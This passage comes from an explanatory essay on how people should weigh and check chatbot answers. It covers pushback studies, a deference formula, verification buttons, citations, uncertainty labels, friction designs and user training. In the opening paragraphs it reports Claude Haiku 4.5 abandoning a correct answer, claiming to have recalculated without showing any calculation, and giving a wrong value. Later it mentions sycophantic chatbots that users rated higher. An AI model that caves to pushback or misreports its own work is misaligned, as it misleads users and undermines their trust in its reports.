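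Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems show how much it can matter whether a model writes out its calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15% of replies when asked again without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. About nine in ten of the challenged replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion. In one such case, it had worked through 54 steps to a correct conclusion. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

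A model's claim to have recalculated is therefore useless without the calculation. A calculation can also mislead if nobody checks it. Huang and Zhang put complete workings into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, some of them with an error planted in one step. Under one kind of challenge, the model corrected 57% of the flawed workings and abandoned 6% of the sound ones. Under another, it corrected 38% and abandoned 4%. If 10% of workings were flawed, one that the model withdrew would have about a 51% chance of being flawed under either challenge, compared with 16% in the earlier example.

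But the flawed working also protected the wrong answer, reducing the effect of the challenges by 29 and 41 percentage points compared with a wrong answer that had no working. This test used one model and a small set of problems, and a further set didn't clearly confirm that sound working protected right answers. A user who asks for the steps should check them, because the model may keep to them even when they contain a mistake.

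Training a model to stand firm can also make it reject valid corrections, and a user learns no more from challenging a chatbot that never changes its answer than from challenging one that always does. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading arguments, it gave up 7% of its right answers on knowledge questions, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 14% of valid corrections, down from 99%. When trained on both misleading and valid arguments, it accepted 89% of valid corrections but still gave up 74% of its right answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns that training a model not to give way without evidence can make it worse at accepting evidence.

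She can test her own chatbot by challenging an answer she has already verified. If she asks "Are you sure?" about the 400 pupils and it withdraws the figure, she knows that it sometimes withdraws correct answers. A few such tests won't show reliably how often this happens, but they could stop her from taking the next apology as proof that the answer was wrong.

### When to move towards the model

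Philosophers have studied how far people should change their minds when someone disagrees with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and were equally careful, each has as much reason to suspect her own answer as her friend's. Adam Elga defends the "equal weight view", the view that people should give such a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly replies that the quality of the reasoning counts too, so the friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds to keep her answer than the friend who made a mistake.

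An expert's opinion deserves more weight than a layperson's. Someone who disagrees with a radiologist about an X-ray should usually give up his own reading, even if he can't follow the radiologist's explanation.

A chatbot doesn't fit permanently into either role. It may be far better than the governor at statistics and far worse at predicting what her teachers will accept. What matters is how reliable each of them is on the kind of question they disagree about. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, the user is right on such questions with probability *u*, the model is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

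chance that the model is right = *m*(1 − *u*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *m*)]

| User's reliability | Model's reliability | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 60% | 7% |

The second row is the case of the two friends, and the first is closer to the patient and the radiologist. Someone in the first row who always trusted her own judgement would be wrong in six out of seven disagreements, so doing this would make her less accurate even if it felt like independent thinking.

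The case for deferring to the model depends on how often it is right, so it doesn't require the model to understand anything. People rely on a calculator because it is nearly always right. In the hotel-review task from Berger and colleagues' datasets, people working alone did hardly better than guessing. The AI would have been right in about 87% of disagreements on that task if its errors were independent of theirs. Across all ten datasets, it was right in about 62% of disagreements.

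Knowing which row applies is hard. In the larger Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders rated consultants' work on developing a new product about 32% higher when the consultants had GPT-4, but GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the brand case. Both tasks resembled their normal work, and there was no obvious sign of which one GPT-4 would handle badly. A chatbot's record on similar questions is therefore a better guide than its reputation or its score on a broad test.

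The formula also assumes that the model's answer is independent of the governor's opinion, so she should get that answer before she tells the model what she thinks.

She should shift her view towards the chatbot's when it has a better record on the question than she does and her own view rests on memory or a hunch. For instance, she may believe that the trial proves the programme adds a point, while the chatbot says a trial of 400 pupils can't rule out that the programme has no effect. If she has never studied statistics, she should become less sure. If £20,000 depended on the answer, she should also ask a statistician.

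The chatbot's general reliability matters much less once she has checked the particular point. If the trial report gives 400 pupils and the chatbot still gives 4,000, she should believe the report, however reliable the chatbot usually is. She also has good reason to hold her position when it depends on information the chatbot doesn't have, such as which pupils struggle most or what happened when the school last bought a reading programme. She can give the chatbot that information and see whether its advice changes.

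In some disagreements, neither side is more reliable than the other. The governor decided that an extra point was worth £5 per pupil, and the chatbot may suggest that £20 is reasonable. It can tell her what other schools spend or remind her of a benefit she had overlooked, and she may revise her figure. But being better at arithmetic gives it no special authority over how the school should value its money.

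## What helps people check and reason better

Everything the governor has done so far depended on her remembering to do it. Researchers have tried building such habits into chatbots or teaching them to people, and have often tested the results by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot with or without the new feature. The interventions act at different moments and address different faults.

| Intervention | When it acts | Fault it mainly targets |
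|---|---|---|
| A button that checks the answer against evidence | After the answer | False claims |
| Links and quoted passages | While the user reads | Claims that the source doesn't support |
| Wording or labels that express uncertainty | While the user reads | False claims that the model was unsure of |
| Asking for the user's own answer first | Before the answer | Framing and one-sided selection |
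| Questions in place of answers | During the conversation | Weak inference and hidden assumptions |
| Counter-arguments beside the output | While the user reads | One-sided selection and hidden value judgements |
| Written reasons for accepting or rejecting | Before the user acts | Any fault that the user can put into words |
| Training | Before the user opens the chatbot | Whatever the course covers |

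Buttons, links and uncertainty labels help mainly with facts. Most of the others aim to improve reasoning.

### Verification buttons

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was optional in one version and required in another. The rest had neither the icon nor the button.

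The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which is discouraging because major chatbots already display similar warnings. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and people who checked were less likely to accept the false claim. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked.

People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of what checking does. The chatbot also gave everyone false information, so someone who distrusted every answer would have looked like a perfect user. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button would also reassure people about correct answers.

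A button like this could have caught the governor's false pupil count, but probably not the missing comparison group.

### Why a bad citation can still reassure

Links are a simpler aid, but they can have the opposite effect from the one designers want. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they checked the citations.

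Ding and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that trust and monitoring are opposites because people who trust someone don't keep checking up on them. A citation shows readers that they could check the claim, and that seems to reassure even those who don't. It also suggests that somebody has already done some work. One of eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Readers who don't open the link get the same impression whether or not the page supports the claim.

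Putting the supporting passage next to a claim can help people check it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check and made invented claims easier to spot. This is the preference of only eight people, but earlier research they cite found that showing evidence in dropdown panels made people engage with it more when judging claims. In another study they cite, people who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though they still over-relied on it somewhat.

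Even an accurate quotation can leave out something important, such as the comparison group's scores.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could also tell users how confident it is, so that they know when to check. Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question, about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. Many screenshots also included a label, percentage or sentence indicating high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

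Among people who saw some expression of confidence, the average ratings of the answer's accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers presented with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers presented with low confidence | 3.62 |

Confidence signals therefore influenced people about as much as the truth did, and both effects were small. Because the signals were unrelated to accuracy, the experiment can't show how much reliable ones would help, but it suggests that unreliable ones would do some harm.

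People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Some interviewees took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The same score could make one person check more and another check less.

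*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used confidence scores from the model itself. The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, along with links and a search panel. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no scores.

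None of the displays made people more accurate. People who saw no scores got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Scoring each step made people check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%, and agreement rose for both wrong and right answers.

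This is partly because models often report high confidence in wrong answers. But the fall in checking is a separate problem, and more accurate confidence scores might make it worse, since people would have more reason to rely on the score instead of checking the source.

Plain wording may work better than numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. In a six-person pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure", and 30% when it didn't. The pilot is too small to rely on, but its result justifies a larger study.

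### Asking for the user's answer first

The governor protected herself from the chatbot's framing by writing down her four-point condition before she read anything. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested a similar approach. Participants wrote an essay based on a set of documents, with access to a model either from the start or only after working alone. Starting alone improved critical thinking when participants had enough time, but not when they were rushed.

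With enough time, people who had access to the model throughout saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies, compared with 3.7 for people who got access late. But the people with access throughout wrote essays that overlapped more with the replies, and they seemed to think less beyond them. Late access appeared to help people notice points against their own side. One participant's final essay included a financial argument from the model that wasn't in the earlier draft.

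Software can make people draft a tentative answer before the model replies. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately less convenient versions, and with no AI. The version that required a draft first raised their sense of owning the text by about one point on a five-point scale and frustrated them less than the other five did, but they didn't remember their paragraphs any better. The study didn't measure whether people accepted fewer errors.

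### Questions in place of answers

Another of Chen and Gero's versions replied only with questions. It nearly doubled the average writing time, from about three minutes to six, which was longer than people took with no AI. But participants later recalled 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% after using the ordinary chatbot. Some found the questions useful for working out what they thought. Another participant already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, so the questions only got in the way.

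University and college instructors reacted in much the same way in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025). They typically sent ten messages to a chatbot that asked questions and four to one that gave long answers. They more often said they had learned something from the questioning chatbot, but those who wanted an immediate answer preferred the other one.

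Sending more messages doesn't necessarily mean reasoning better. A 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, described in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), tested reasoning more directly. People identified logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI system framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. A chatbot built this way might ask the governor "Does a rise in scores show that the programme caused it?", and she would have to work out the answer.

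Favero and colleagues built a tutor of this kind for school essays. It finds a weakness in a pupil's argument and asks about it. In "Think" mode the pupil works on the idea, and in "Write" mode the tutor helps plan a revision without supplying any wording. The researchers randomly assigned 65 secondary-school pupils to this tutor or to an ordinary educational chatbot with the same interface and underlying model.

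Pupils with the tutor spent more of their conversation on ideas, 56% compared with 44%. The effect on their essays is less clear, because the sample was too small for a firm comparison of the two chatbots. About 40% of all the pupils improved their essay scores, and the gains were associated with carrying an idea from the discussion into a revision.

The tutor doesn't check facts, so a pupil could use it to build a careful argument on a false figure.

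### Tools that leave the planning to the writer

Some writing tools offer drafts but try to leave the planning to the student. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of one such tool, VISAR, in a university writing course with 49 students. VISAR lets students lay out claims and evidence as a map linked to the text. It can also suggest evidence and counter-arguments, point out possible weaknesses in logic, or generate a rough new draft.

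An expert scored 37 of the essays. Students who used the suggestions one standard deviation more scored 0.88 points higher on the clarity of their claims (the average was 3.9). Those who regenerated drafts more scored 0.90 points lower. Students who used the map more tended to treat opposing views better, so the map is the feature most relevant to one-sided selection.

These figures are adjusted for how much students used the other features, but the study had no control group. Stronger writers may have preferred suggestions to new drafts, and struggling writers may have pressed "regenerate" because their essays were already weak.

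### An AI that argues back

Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar makes a more radical proposal in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" and criticize the user's work instead of doing it. In his example, a chatbot is asked how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and replies with what it calls the general consensus. Checking the facts can't settle whether that is a good answer. Sarkar suggests the system could instead show the evidence for and against its claims, add questions about its sources, or point out the reader's biases.

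He expected constant criticism to annoy people and left open how many challenges to show and when. An early test, *It makes you think* (2025), gave 24 people AI-generated shortlists with and without short critical comments. The comments prompted critical thinking, but the study mainly examined people's experience of using them, and it describes their impact as hard to quantify.

A larger test produced a mostly null result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to judge an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

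People who examined assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, examining assumptions was associated with less than half the odds of judging the output correctly, compared with being given no questions (odds ratio 0.45).

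The experiment doesn't show that the assumptions questions work better than no questions, which is what a designer deciding whether to add them needs to know. So Ghosh and colleagues are too generous in recommending them as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. Participants rated the combination of both sets of questions the most helpful, although it didn't make them significantly more accurate either. Sarkar's proposal is still reasonable, but there isn't good evidence that it helps people catch errors.

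### Writing down a reason

The best result comes from a simpler requirement, that people write down why they accept or reject each AI suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students in a data science course write a short research proposal and then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four contained an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an invalid inference, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The main comparison covered 129 students, who all accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Some also had to write down their reasons.

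| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% | 0.49 |
| Decision with a written reason | 41% | 86% | 1.31 |

The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, is the measure of discrimination used earlier for Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Writing a reason improved discrimination about as much as pay and immediate feedback did for those puzzles. Unlike feedback, writing a reason doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so the governor could do it at home.

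It also includes both fake references, which students can expose by looking them up, and invalid inferences, which they have to reason to detect. The students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their written reasons were superficial. Some didn't know enough about the subject to see what was wrong, and having to explain a decision can't give them that knowledge.

### Training, and whether the gains last

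Training could help people with any chatbot, including those whose makers add no safeguards. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned 274 people to either a role-play about how a model learns or a control activity. Those who did the role-play rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 compared with 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations.

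A higher self-rating doesn't show that people catch more errors. Getting more out of a model is also a different skill from judging its answers. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants given GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts did worse on the brand case than those given only GPT-4.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of training for teachers in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*. They point out that the evidence for it comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what people do afterwards. They trained 87 educators, then analysed the 214 chatbots these educators built and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. As the title indicates, the educators' testing didn't match how people went on to use the chatbots.

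There is little evidence on whether any of these gains last. Sarkar cites older research on computer-assisted learning that found lasting improvements in reading comprehension when software periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from a text. But the recent experiments with chatbots mostly measured people while the prompt was still in front of them. If the governor's chatbot asked her for reasons for a month and then stopped, she might or might not keep writing them. To find out, researchers would have to remove the prompt and then give people flawed answers again.

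### The price of friction

Designers call a deliberate obstacle like this "friction". It takes effort every time, whether or not the answer is wrong. Suppose that writing a reason always reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 24 percentage points, as it did for Tao and colleagues' students. The table shows how many reasons someone would have to write to catch one more wrong answer.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Extra errors stopped per 1,000 answers | Reasons written per error stopped |
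|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 120 | 8 |
| 10% | 24 | 42 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 417 |

Friction that seems worthwhile in an experiment could therefore feel pointless in everyday use. All six of Chen and Gero's designs increased workload and frustration, and some users worked around them. When one design required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant padded them with repeated letters and another pasted in the model's previous replies. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or complex.

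Friction can also make people reject more right answers. Tao and colleagues found no sign of this, but Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct responses. Suppose a prompt led people to reject 24 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. Its value would depend on how often the chatbot was wrong. If half of 1,000 answers were wrong, people would reject 120 more wrong answers and 25 more right ones. If a tenth were wrong, they would reject 24 more wrong answers and 45 more right ones.

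That could still be a good tradeoff for a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one. It would be a poor one for restaurant recommendations, or where people already reject too much good advice, as they did in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

### Who should carry the burden

The governor could take a course, the chatbot's designers could add a prompt, or its developers could make the model more accurate. Some evidence supports each approach.

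The argument for training people to check AI answers is that only they can do some of the work. Only the governor knows that she is worried about struggling readers and that an extra point is worth £5 per pupil to her. Most users seem to accept this role, since nine in ten people in F-Secure's survey said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. But people who know the risks still make mistakes. Doctors with training in AI showed automation bias, and lawyers have filed invented cases after reading about colleagues who did the same.

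Advocates of better design reply that today's interfaces encourage the mistakes. Tao and colleagues note that writing assistants typically list many changes and then offer to apply them all. Users can accept everything with one click, but to choose among the changes they must judge and act on each one. It seems unfair to blame them for taking the option the designer made easiest. Sarkar writes that system designers have an opportunity "(and responsibility)" to support critical thinking, and Sundar hopes his results will persuade AI companies to build more verification tools.

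Companies may have little reason to do so if customers prefer a chatbot that doesn't interrupt them. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the sycophantic chatbot, which made them surer they were in the right. Features meant to help can also backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues' step-by-step scores were intended to help people judge answers, but they led people to open fewer sources.

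More accurate models would reduce the number of errors people accept without requiring extra work from them. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people accept 65% of the wrong ones, they accept 65 wrong answers. At the rates in Tao and colleagues' experiment, requiring written reasons would reduce that to 41. A model that gave 63 wrong answers instead of 100 would achieve the same reduction without that requirement. Warren and colleagues also conclude that accuracy and access to reliable information shape people's perceptions of AI more than any label does, though this is partly because they told participants whether the answer was right.

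The calculation assumes that people would keep accepting 65% of the errors, but they might accept a larger share as errors became rarer. It also counts only wrong answers, not accurate ones that leave out something important.
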